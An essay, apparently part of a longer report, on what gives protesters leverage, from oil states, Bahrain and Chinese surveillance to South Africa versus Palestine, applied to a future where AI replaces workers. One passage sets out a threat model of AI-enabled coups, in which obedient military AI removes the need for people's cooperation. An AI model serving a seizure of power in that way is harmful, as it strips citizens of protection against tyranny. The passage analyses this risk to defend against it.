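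Other research gives more weight to workers' position in the economy. In *Who Revolts?* (2019), the political scientists Sirianne Dahlum, Carl Henrik Knutsen and Tore Wig found that protest movements dominated by industrial workers or the urban middle class were more likely than others to bring democracy. The link was clearest for industrial workers, but they are also unusually easy to organize because they work side by side in large numbers.

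In January 2011, Tunisia's national union federation allowed regional general strikes, which depended on its members having jobs, and President Zine El Abidine Ben Ali fled within days. In 2013, when the new democracy was close to collapse, the federation led the talks that rescued it, relying mainly on its reputation and its branches around the country. It later shared a Nobel Peace Prize for the talks. People without jobs could build a similar reputation and network of branches, but they would have to do it without a shared workplace or dues taken from wages.

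### Protest in countries with oil and minerals

Rentier theory implies that protest should be rarer and less successful in states that live on oil income. There is fairly consistent evidence that oil makes protests less likely to succeed, but the evidence on whether it makes them rarer is mixed.

A crackdown sometimes ends a protest and sometimes brings out a bigger one. To study why, Girod, Stewart and Walters (2018), in *Mass protests and the resource curse*, used data on mass protests from 1945 to 2006. They found that oil-rich autocracies put down protests by force more effectively than oil-poor ones. They argue that oil helps a ruler withstand criticism at home and abroad and so keep using violence, and that protesters go home when they see it won't stop. Mustafa Kirisci and Emirhan Demirhan also found that nonviolent campaigns were more likely to fail as a state's oil revenue rose.

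Among autocracies between 1945 and 2013, the chance that a new nonviolent campaign would start was slightly higher with a little oil and gas income per person than with none, and close to zero with a large amount. The estimated chance peaked at roughly $10 per person a year. The evidence for the fall at high incomes is much stronger than the evidence for the small rise at low ones.

*Buying Quiescence*, a study of 153 autocratic countries from 1971 to 2016, found no link between reliance on resource income and mass mobilization for democracy. It looked at mobilization in general, while the campaign data include only movements that aimed to remove a government or win independence and drew at least 1,000 people. Reliance also differs from wealth. Angola and Qatar have both relied heavily on oil and gas income, but Qatar has had far more of it to spend on each citizen.

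Mining can provoke protest. In *Concession Stands* (2019), the political scientist Darin Christensen found that the chance of a protest or riot in a part of Africa roughly doubled after a company started mining there, with no increase in rebel activity. Protests were also more likely when world prices for the mineral rose. Christensen argues that residents know the mine is making money but can't tell how much, so they demand more than the company will give. Rising prices had less effect where mining revenue was more transparent. These were mostly local disputes, and residents can disrupt a nearby mine far more easily than a national crowd can threaten a government's income.

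For whole countries, falling prices seem to be the greater danger. *Oil Price Volatility and Political Unrest* (Vadlamannati and de Soysa, 2019) covers 165 countries between 1980 and 2013. Oil producers had more anti-government protests when oil was cheap, unless they had large foreign currency reserves to spend. This fits the idea that rulers spend money to prevent unrest and have trouble when they run short. A government living on AI profits might run short less often if those profits were steadier than oil prices, but nobody yet knows whether they would be.

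### Asking Algerians during an uprising

In February 2019 huge crowds in Algeria, where oil and gas pay for much of the state, began marching every week against President Abdelaziz Bouteflika's plan to run for a fifth term. During the protests, Kubinec and Milner (2022), in *Taxes in the Time of Revolution*, tested experimentally whether reminding people what they got from oil would make them less willing to protest.

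The researchers recruited 5,968 Algerians through Facebook advertisements between April and July. People in some groups said how much they had spent on fuel, taxis or taxed goods, and then saw what they would have paid in Tunisia, a neighboring democracy without much oil. Gasoline, for example, would have cost about twice as much. Another group learned that oil's share of the Algerian government's revenue had risen from 34% to 40%.

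All this information made people think slightly better of the government's performance, by 0.3 to 0.5 points on a 10-point scale. On average it didn't change how likely they said they were to join a protest, but the richest became less willing, by nearly 2 points after some of the messages, and very poor people became more willing. Kubinec and Milner suggest that poorer Algerians saw the benefits of oil going mainly to the rich, and resented it.

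The evidence for this split is tentative, because the researchers hadn't included it in the plan they registered beforehand and people were only saying what they might do. The split does make sense, though, since car owners gain more from cheap fuel than people without cars. It also suggests that paying everyone an income from AI might calm people less than a government hoped if the owners of the machines were visibly getting much more.

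The uprising won a partial victory. On April 2, 2019, the army's chief of staff demanded Bouteflika's immediate removal, and the president resigned the same day. The protesters wanted to get rid of the whole ruling elite, but the generals had given up Bouteflika to preserve the system. In December another insider, Abdelmadjid Tebboune, won a presidential election that the protesters had tried to stop. Weekly marches continued until the pandemic, and many activists went to prison.

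### Bahrain in 2011

Starting a protest and winning one depend on different things. People start protesting when they have a grievance and expect others to join them. Whether they win depends on what the government needs from them and whether its forces hold together. Resource income can add to grievances, by giving people something to feel cheated of, while also paying for the means to ignore them. The chance that protest brings down a government in a given year is:

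chance of a fall = chance a campaign starts × chance it wins

Suppose that in a country without oil, a protest campaign starts in 2% of years and has a 50% chance of winning, so protest brings down the government in 1% of years. If oil raised the share of years in which a campaign starts to 3% but cut the chance of winning to 20%, campaigns would be 50% more common, yet they would bring down the government in only 0.6% of years. A study would therefore find a strong resource curse if it counted victories, but no sign of one if it counted protests.

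Bahrain is a small Gulf monarchy. In 2011, oil provided most of the government's revenue. Most citizens were Shia Muslims, while the royal family and nearly all of the security forces were Sunni. That February, after uprisings in Tunisia and Egypt, activists called for protests. The king promised every family about $2,650, but people came out and camped at the Pearl Roundabout in the capital. Police raided the camp and killed four people. A few days later, more than 100,000 people marched, by some estimates, in a country with fewer than 600,000 citizens.

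Turnout in Bahrain was far above the 3.5% of the population that nearly always brought success to nonviolent campaigns in Chenoweth and Stephan's original data. *How Popular Movements Achieve Regime Change*, a newsletter essay by cmarmitage, names Bahrain as the exception. In mid-March about 1,000 Saudi soldiers and 500 police from the United Arab Emirates entered the country. They mostly guarded important sites, which freed Bahrain's own forces to clear the roundabout. Two days later the government demolished the monument at its center.

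Bahrain's national union federation had called a general strike, so the protesters had the kind of organization that Butcher and his co-authors found so helpful. But foreigners held about three-quarters of the country's jobs, and employers dismissed more than 4,000 workers for taking part in the protests or the strike. Most got their jobs back after unions abroad and the International Labour Organization pressured the government. The monarchy survived without giving up any real power.

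Defection was unlikely from the start because Bahrain had for years recruited police and soldiers from Pakistan, Jordan, Syria and Yemen. These recruits had no relatives in the crowd and owed their jobs, and often their citizenship, to the monarchy. Other Gulf monarchies also promised Bahrain $10 billion in aid over ten years. Bahrain shows that a crowd can include a large part of the nation and still lose if the rulers can get their income, workers and police from somewhere else. It can't show what oil does by itself, since religious division and a powerful neighbor mattered at least as much.

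### What surveillance has done in China

AI has so far changed the policing of protest mainly by helping governments find and track people. In *AI-tocracy* (2023), the economists Martin Beraja, Andrew Kao, David Yang and Noam Yuchtman combined records of about 9,000 incidents of unrest in China with nearly 3 million government contracts. After unrest in an area, the local police bought more facial-recognition technology. The economists used the weather, as the Tea Party study did, to test whether the technology reduced unrest. Weather that normally brings people out to protest led to less unrest in places that had already bought more of it.

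That is probably the best evidence so far that AI reduces protest, but it has limits. The data come from news reports, which miss many incidents in a country with heavy censorship. Police who buy more AI may also be improving in other ways. And the study doesn't measure whether protesters get what they want.

Surveillance can stop a protest before anyone has to confront a crowd. In June 2022, people who couldn't withdraw their savings from several rural banks in Henan province planned to protest in the city of Zhengzhou. Officials changed the COVID health codes on 1,317 customers' phones to red, which barred them from traveling or entering public places. After a public outcry, the city punished five officials. In July hundreds of customers protested there, and men in plain clothes beat them. The next day the authorities announced they would start repaying the smaller accounts.

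Cebul and the political scientist Jonathan Pinckney argue that preventive repression of this sort also makes defection less likely. Soldiers usually refuse orders when they are facing a large, peaceful crowd. If the police detain the organizers at home the week before, no crowd forms and no soldier has to decide whether to obey. Russia has used the same approach. In 2023 Reuters reviewed more than 2,000 Russian court cases and found that facial recognition had helped the police arrest hundreds of protesters, some before they had protested.

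China couldn't prevent protests against COVID lockdowns from spreading to many cities in November 2022, after a fire killed ten people in Ürümqi. The police used phone data to trace people who had attended. But within two weeks the government dropped most of its restrictions. The protests probably hastened the decision, although the virus was already spreading beyond control and the lockdowns were damaging the economy.

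Surveillance in China has also needed an enormous number of people. Xinjiang, the most heavily monitored region, advertised more than 90,000 security jobs in the year to mid-2017, while installing cameras and software. In *The Sentinel State* (2024), the political scientist Minxin Pei argues that the system's main strength is its organization, including informants who make up around 1% of the population. So far AI has mostly made human police more effective.

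### If fewer people have to obey

No government is known to have put down a mass protest with machines that chose their own targets. In February 2024, police in the Indian state of Haryana used human-piloted drones to drop tear gas on farmers marching toward Delhi, and some of the farmers flew kites to tangle the propellers. Any claim about what would happen if machines replaced most police and soldiers is therefore a forecast based on indirect evidence.

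The forecast starts from simple arithmetic. Suppose an order to shoot has to pass through several people, any one of whom could stop it by refusing:

chance that everyone obeys = (1 − chance that each refuses)ⁿ

where n is the number of people. If each has a 10% chance of refusing, an order that needs 30 people goes through only 4% of the time, while one that needs three goes through 73% of the time. Real refusals are less independent than this, since soldiers watch what others do, and a commander can replace someone who says no. Both make large forces less of an obstacle than the formula implies.

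A ruler could also benefit well before machines replaced everyone. If only 5,000 soldiers in an army of 100,000 would reliably fire on a crowd, machines that let each of them do the work of 20 would give the ruler as much usable force as if the whole army were loyal. Bahrain had to recruit abroad and borrow troops from its neighbors to get forces it could trust, and most rulers don't have neighbors willing to send troops.

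On the other hand, machines need people to build, repair and update them, and those people could refuse too. A few hundred engineers might be able to ground an army of drones. But rulers could choose such a small group for its loyalty, pay it very well and watch it closely. The engineers would also be far from the crowd. Unlike the soldiers in Belgrade or Seoul, an engineer installing an update months earlier could not see the people it might hurt.

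In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that the need for many people's cooperation has been one of the main protections against a seizure of power, and that AI could remove it. They propose building military AI systems to refuse illegal orders, dividing control of them among several bodies and letting outsiders check them for hidden loyalties. These safeguards could stop a general or a president who plainly breaks the law. They would do less against a government that first changes the law to ban the protest, because an AI system built to refuse only illegal orders would then obey, while a conscript could still refuse.

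## Pressure through others when the target does not need you

When soldiers refuse to clear a square, the protesters win through people the ruler needs, even if he needs nothing from the protesters. This is *indirect leverage*, or pressure through a third party whom the target needs. If machines made most people's work unnecessary, indirect leverage might be the main kind those people had left.

### The great chain of nonviolence

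Ralph Summy, a peace researcher at the University of Queensland, addressed the common objection that nonviolence fails against ruthless opponents. He thought an opponent's dependence on the resisters mattered as much as its cruelty. Sharp had assumed that rulers depend heavily on the people they rule, but Summy pointed out that some rulers want nothing from a particular group, which then has little to gain by refusing to cooperate. A ruler can treat people he doesn't need as brutally as people he considers subhuman, and Summy thought the worst brutality usually occurred when both conditions were present.

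His solution came from Johan Galtung, a Norwegian sociologist who helped found peace research. Galtung's "great chain of nonviolence" deals with the social and psychological distance between oppressors and oppressed, according to civilresistance.info's *Johan Galtung*. People whom the opponent won't listen to appeal to a group slightly closer to the opponent, which appeals to another, until the pressure reaches someone the opponent can't ignore. Summy added that people may need such a chain even when nobody despises them, because the opponent can do without them. Workers who lost their jobs to AI could easily be in that position, since they might be fellow citizens and even relatives of the people in charge and still have nothing to withhold.

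One of Summy's examples was the Vietnam War. The US government needed nothing from the Vietnamese communists, but it needed American voters, soldiers and young people willing to be drafted, and many of them turned against the war. The example is a poor test of nonviolence, though, because the communists were also fighting, and the deaths of about 58,000 Americans in the war gave those voters and soldiers much of their reason to object.

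His other example, the US civil rights movement, fits better. He thought that Black southerners had very little leverage over the white officials who governed them, and that they won because northerners pressed the national government to act. This understates their direct leverage. They made up about three-quarters of the bus passengers in Montgomery, Alabama, and their boycott of 1955–56 cost the bus company a great deal of money. But the city held out for more than a year and desegregated its buses only after the Supreme Court ruled against it.

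### Workers South Africa could not do without

Scholars and activists most often compare Black South Africans with Palestinians. Under apartheid, South Africa's white minority kept political power for itself while Black workers did most of the labor in mines, in factories and on farms. For a long time this gave the workers little leverage. Black miners' real wages did not rise between 1911 and 1969, according to *Un camino insurgente a la democracia* (Wood 2001), the Spanish version of an article on how South Africa and El Salvador became democracies. Black unions were illegal, and the pass laws let the government send workers who lacked an employer's backing to rural reserves. Workers began to gain leverage after a wave of strikes in Durban in 1973, when organizers built unions that the government failed to contain.

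Elisabeth Wood, an American political scientist, interviewed South African business leaders and concluded that the unrest had changed what they wanted. Most had profited from cheap, tightly controlled labor. But investment fell as strikes and protests spread, and the country's currency lost 34% of its value between 1983 and 1985. A study she cites found that political instability, measured by strikes and political detentions, explained most of the fall in investment from 1971 to 1992. A mining official told her that in the worst areas, barricades often kept a fifth of the workforce from arriving in the morning.

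In 1987 the mineworkers' union struck for three weeks. The companies dismissed tens of thousands of strikers and gave almost nothing on wages, so by the usual measure the strike failed. But an executive told Wood that it had cost the companies $150 million and that they had learned the value of a settlement both sides could call a win. Although the mines could replace particular miners, and had long recruited in neighboring countries, nobody could replace the Black workforce of the whole economy.

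Business leaders then put pressure on the government. In September 1985 a group of top executives flew to Zambia to meet the African National Congress (ANC), the banned movement that led the opposition to apartheid. By the end of the decade nearly all the main business organizations wanted negotiations. President F. W. de Klerk released the ANC's Nelson Mandela in 1990, and South Africans of all races voted together for the first time in 1994.

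*Forging Democracy from Below*, Wood's book on the two countries, argues that a bargain was possible because the two sides needed each other economically. Peace would restore income that both were losing to strikes, boycotts and sanctions. The ANC accepted strong protection for existing property, and business accepted majority rule. Mine owners who had replaced their miners with machines would have had much less to gain from such a deal.

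El Salvador complicates the argument. During the civil war that began in 1980, sabotage and land reform hurt the coffee, cotton and sugar estates, and rich families moved their money into trade and services. They no longer relied on soldiers to keep farm workers obedient, so democracy threatened them less. An elite that needs less labor can therefore become more willing to share power, at least if it used to depend on forced or nearly forced labor. But these families still needed shop assistants and customers.

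### Workers Israel could replace

In 2019 a group of 19 young Palestinians visited South Africa to compare their struggle with the one against apartheid. MERIP's *Moving Beyond the Apartheid Analogy in Palestine and South Africa* (2020), an openly pro-Palestinian account of the trip, plausibly argues that Black workers could make South Africa ungovernable by striking because white South Africans relied on them. It contrasts this with the Zionist movement, which had tried from the beginning to build its economy on Jewish labor. Israel hired growing numbers of Palestinians after it occupied the West Bank and Gaza in 1967, but in 1987 they still made up only about 7% of the people working in Israel.

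Israel did depend on Palestinian workers in some industries. In the mid-1980s they made up more than a third of its construction workers, according to *Palestinian Labor Migration to Israel since Oslo and Beyond* (Farsakh, 2002). When Israel closed its borders with the territories for several weeks during the 1991 Gulf War, building work almost stopped, according to *Labour migration*, a briefing from Germany's civic education agency (bpb).

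From 1993 Israel regularly used closures to defend against attacks on its civilians. The United Nations counted 28 days of closure in 1992 and 125 in 1995. In a closure the government keeps out people who want to work, which is the opposite of a strike, but closures give a rough idea of what a long strike would have cost. Builders looked for other workers, and employers lobbied to recruit abroad. *Reforming Policies on Foreign Workers in Israel*, an OECD paper, says the government designed its foreign worker program to replace Palestinian commuters. By 1998 Israel had an estimated 150,000–200,000 workers from overseas, nearly twice the number of Palestinians.

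But the Palestinians' jobs did not disappear for good. The figures below also draw on Bank of Israel's *Expansion of Palestinian Employment in Israel and Its Characteristics* and The Media Line's *Foreign Workers Replace Palestinian Labor in Israel, Face Hurdles*. They are only roughly comparable because some counts include groups, such as workers from East Jerusalem, that others leave out.

| Date | Palestinians working in Israel | Source |
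|---|---|---|
| 1992 | About 116,000 | Farsakh |
| 1995 | About 32,000 in an average month | United Nations |
| Mid-2000 | 136,000 | Farsakh |
| March 2001, during the second Palestinian uprising | Under 55,000 | Farsakh |
| 2014 | About 92,000, or 2.2% of all employees | Bank of Israel |
| Before October 2023 | Roughly 100,000 | The Media Line |
| Since October 2023 | About 8,000 | The Media Line |

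Foreign workers replaced many Palestinians in the mid-1990s, but by mid-2000 more Palestinians worked in Israel than before the closures. Farsakh explains that Israeli builders trusted Palestinian subcontractors who spoke Hebrew, that small firms had trouble getting foreign workers, and that the government preferred laborers who went home at night. After Hamas's attack in October 2023, Israel again shut out nearly all Palestinian workers, and in 2025 it issued almost 61,000 new permits to foreign workers.

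The return of these jobs in the late 1990s probably restored little leverage. A permit lasted two months and tied its holder to one employer, and many West Bank workers had no permit at all, so a striker could easily lose his job. The government had also shown that it would accept labor shortages for the sake of security. The most telling difference from South Africa is that Israeli builders lobbied for permission to hire another workforce, whereas South African executives lobbied for a political settlement because they couldn't find one.

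Mona Younis's 2000 book on the ANC and the Palestine Liberation Organization (PLO) is the fullest comparison of the two movements and covers the 1910s to the 1990s. She found that they developed in similar ways. Elites led both at first, broader groups took over after the 1940s, and mass uprisings in the 1980s made both more democratic and more successful. The ANC achieved more, she argued, largely because South Africa's settlers had brought Black people into their economy, where they could form powerful unions. Israel had mostly kept Palestinians out of its economy, so their working class remained small and divided.

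### Other reasons the two struggles ended differently

Foreign governments treated the two countries very differently. In 1986 the US Congress imposed sanctions on South Africa over President Reagan's veto, whereas Israel receives $3.8 billion a year in American military aid. Younis thought that international support depended heavily on a movement's own success, so it couldn't explain that success by itself. Wood argues similarly about sanctions, citing a study that found they became more numerous and severe as more Black workers went on strike. This argument is reasonable for South Africa but less convincing for the Palestinians, whose first uprising, from 1987, was largely unarmed and got worldwide attention without bringing comparable sanctions on Israel.

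Attacks on Israeli civilians also made many Israelis willing to accept separation, even when it hurt builders and farmers. The ANC's armed wing killed far fewer civilians. The end of the Cold War also helped the ANC, because it weakened the South African government's claim to be holding back communism.

The two movements also wanted different things. Black South Africans demanded equal rights in a country they would go on sharing with whites, while by the 1990s the PLO wanted a separate state on land where Israel was building settlements. Farsakh reports that the number of settlers, including those in East Jerusalem, rose from 250,000 to 360,000 between 1993 and 2000. Palestinian workers built many of the new homes.

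The leaders' positions also differed, according to MERIP. The ANC negotiated its settlement after its prisoners had been freed and its exiles had come home. The PLO's leaders were still in exile when they reached their first agreement with Israel in 1993, and they depended on Arab governments that had their own interests.

The effect of population numbers is hard to separate from that of labor, though Younis thought other writers had made too much of the numbers. About one in seven South Africans was white, far too few to do all the country's work, whereas Jews were roughly half the people in Israel and the territories combined. With only two cases, nobody can say how much each factor contributed. Labor explains well why South African business turned against apartheid. It explains less well why Israel kept the territories, which it might have done even if it had needed every Palestinian worker.

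### What makes a third party act

Indirect leverage works only if the third party has its own power over the target and a reason to use it. The environmental groups that supported the Shell strikers in 1973 wanted to put pressure on the company but had little power over it. The banks that lent to South Africa had power over its government for years before they had a reason to use it.

In 1985 those banks acted out of self-interest. Chase Manhattan stopped renewing its South African loans that July, and its chairman said the country had become too risky. Other banks followed, and within weeks the government had to suspend repayment of much of its foreign debt. Few of the bankers needed to care about apartheid, as long as unrest made them doubt they would be repaid.

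Conscience had more to do with it in El Salvador. In November 1989 soldiers murdered six Jesuit priests, and the US Congress renewed its opposition to funding the Salvadoran army. The army could not fight the guerrillas without American money, and Wood counts the change in American policy among the reasons the army accepted negotiations. But American aid had continued after Salvadoran soldiers killed hundreds of villagers at El Mozote in 1981. The contrast fits Galtung's idea of distance, since the priests were well-known scholars with friends at American universities, while the villagers were poor and few Americans had heard of them.

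Repression can also bring in outsiders who had stayed neutral. Researchers call this backfire, and Onken and colleagues argue that it depends on whether people see the protesters' cause as legitimate and the violence against them as excessive. Backfire is less likely when protesters riot. It also requires people to see the repression, which is less visible when organizers are arrested early.

Law can give a third party a reason to act that doesn't depend on sympathy, as in the Supreme Court's ruling against segregation on Montgomery's buses, but someone must still enforce the decision. Kinship can keep a soldier from firing on a crowd, but it does little for strangers in another city.

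Palestinians have tried to build a chain of this kind. According to the Carnegie Endowment, a coalition of political parties, unions and other groups called in July 2005 for boycotts, divestment and sanctions against Israel. They asked foreign consumers, companies and governments to use leverage over Israel that Palestinians lacked. MERIP credits the movement with hundreds of successful campaigns, but these have not ended the occupation. More than 30 American states have adopted laws or orders against boycotting Israel, which made joining the chain riskier.

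A third party also has to be able to bear its own losses from applying pressure. Suppose an AI company earns $20 billion a year in a group of foreign countries, and people who have lost their jobs at home want it to pay $5 billion a year into an income fund. A threat by those countries to shut the company out would be more than enough to make it pay, if the company believed it. But if the countries' economies would lose $100 billion a year without the company's systems, it has little reason to believe the threat.

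### When the third party isn't needed either

In these chains, the people who put pressure on the target still had something it needed. Northern voters could remove a president, bankers could refuse a loan, and American soldiers could stop fighting. Automation in one industry leaves most of those people with their leverage. If machines replaced nearly everyone, most of the possible helpers would lose theirs at about the same time. A truck driver without work could appeal to a nurse, but the hospital might no longer need her either.

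Some groups could still be needed, because they own things, control territory or have unusual skills.

| Possible link | What the target might need from it | Why it might help | How the link could fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investors | Money for new data centers and factories | Legal duties, conscience, fear of losses from unrest | The company can pay for its own expansion, or unrest no longer reduces profits |
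| Allied states | Chips, minerals, customers, military bases | Treaties, pressure from their own voters, fear of instability | They need the target's AI more than it needs them |
| Skilled staff | Knowledge that few others have | Conscience, friends and relatives without work | High pay, selection for loyalty, AI that can do their jobs |
| Rival elites | Their companies, offices or armed supporters | They want public support against a competitor | They make a deal among themselves |

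Investors are a less reliable source of indirect pressure than South Africa's history suggests. They turned against apartheid largely because Black workers and protesters could disrupt the economy, so the pressure they applied depended on power those groups already had. If unrest couldn't interrupt an automated company's production, its shareholders would have no financial reason to care about it. They would have to act out of conscience or because the law required it.

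Allied states could keep more power over AI companies. In 2025, the Dutch company ASML was still the only commercial supplier of the machines that print the most advanced chips, so the Netherlands could seriously harm AI companies by blocking exports. But Dutch politicians answer to Dutch voters, so they would be more likely to use that power to protect jobs or incomes at home than to help unemployed Americans.

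Skilled staff have sometimes used their position on behalf of others. In 2018 thousands of Google employees objected to a contract to help the US military analyze drone footage, and about a dozen resigned. Google, which competes hard for skilled staff, let the contract expire. Other companies took over the work, so the employees had leverage over Google but very little over the military.

Rival elites have reason to help the public only while the public can help them win. In 1867 British Conservatives supported a wider franchise partly to outmaneuver the Liberals, and both parties then had to compete for the new voters. Two AI companies competing for a government contract would have no such reason to seek public support unless voters could still replace the government that awarded it.
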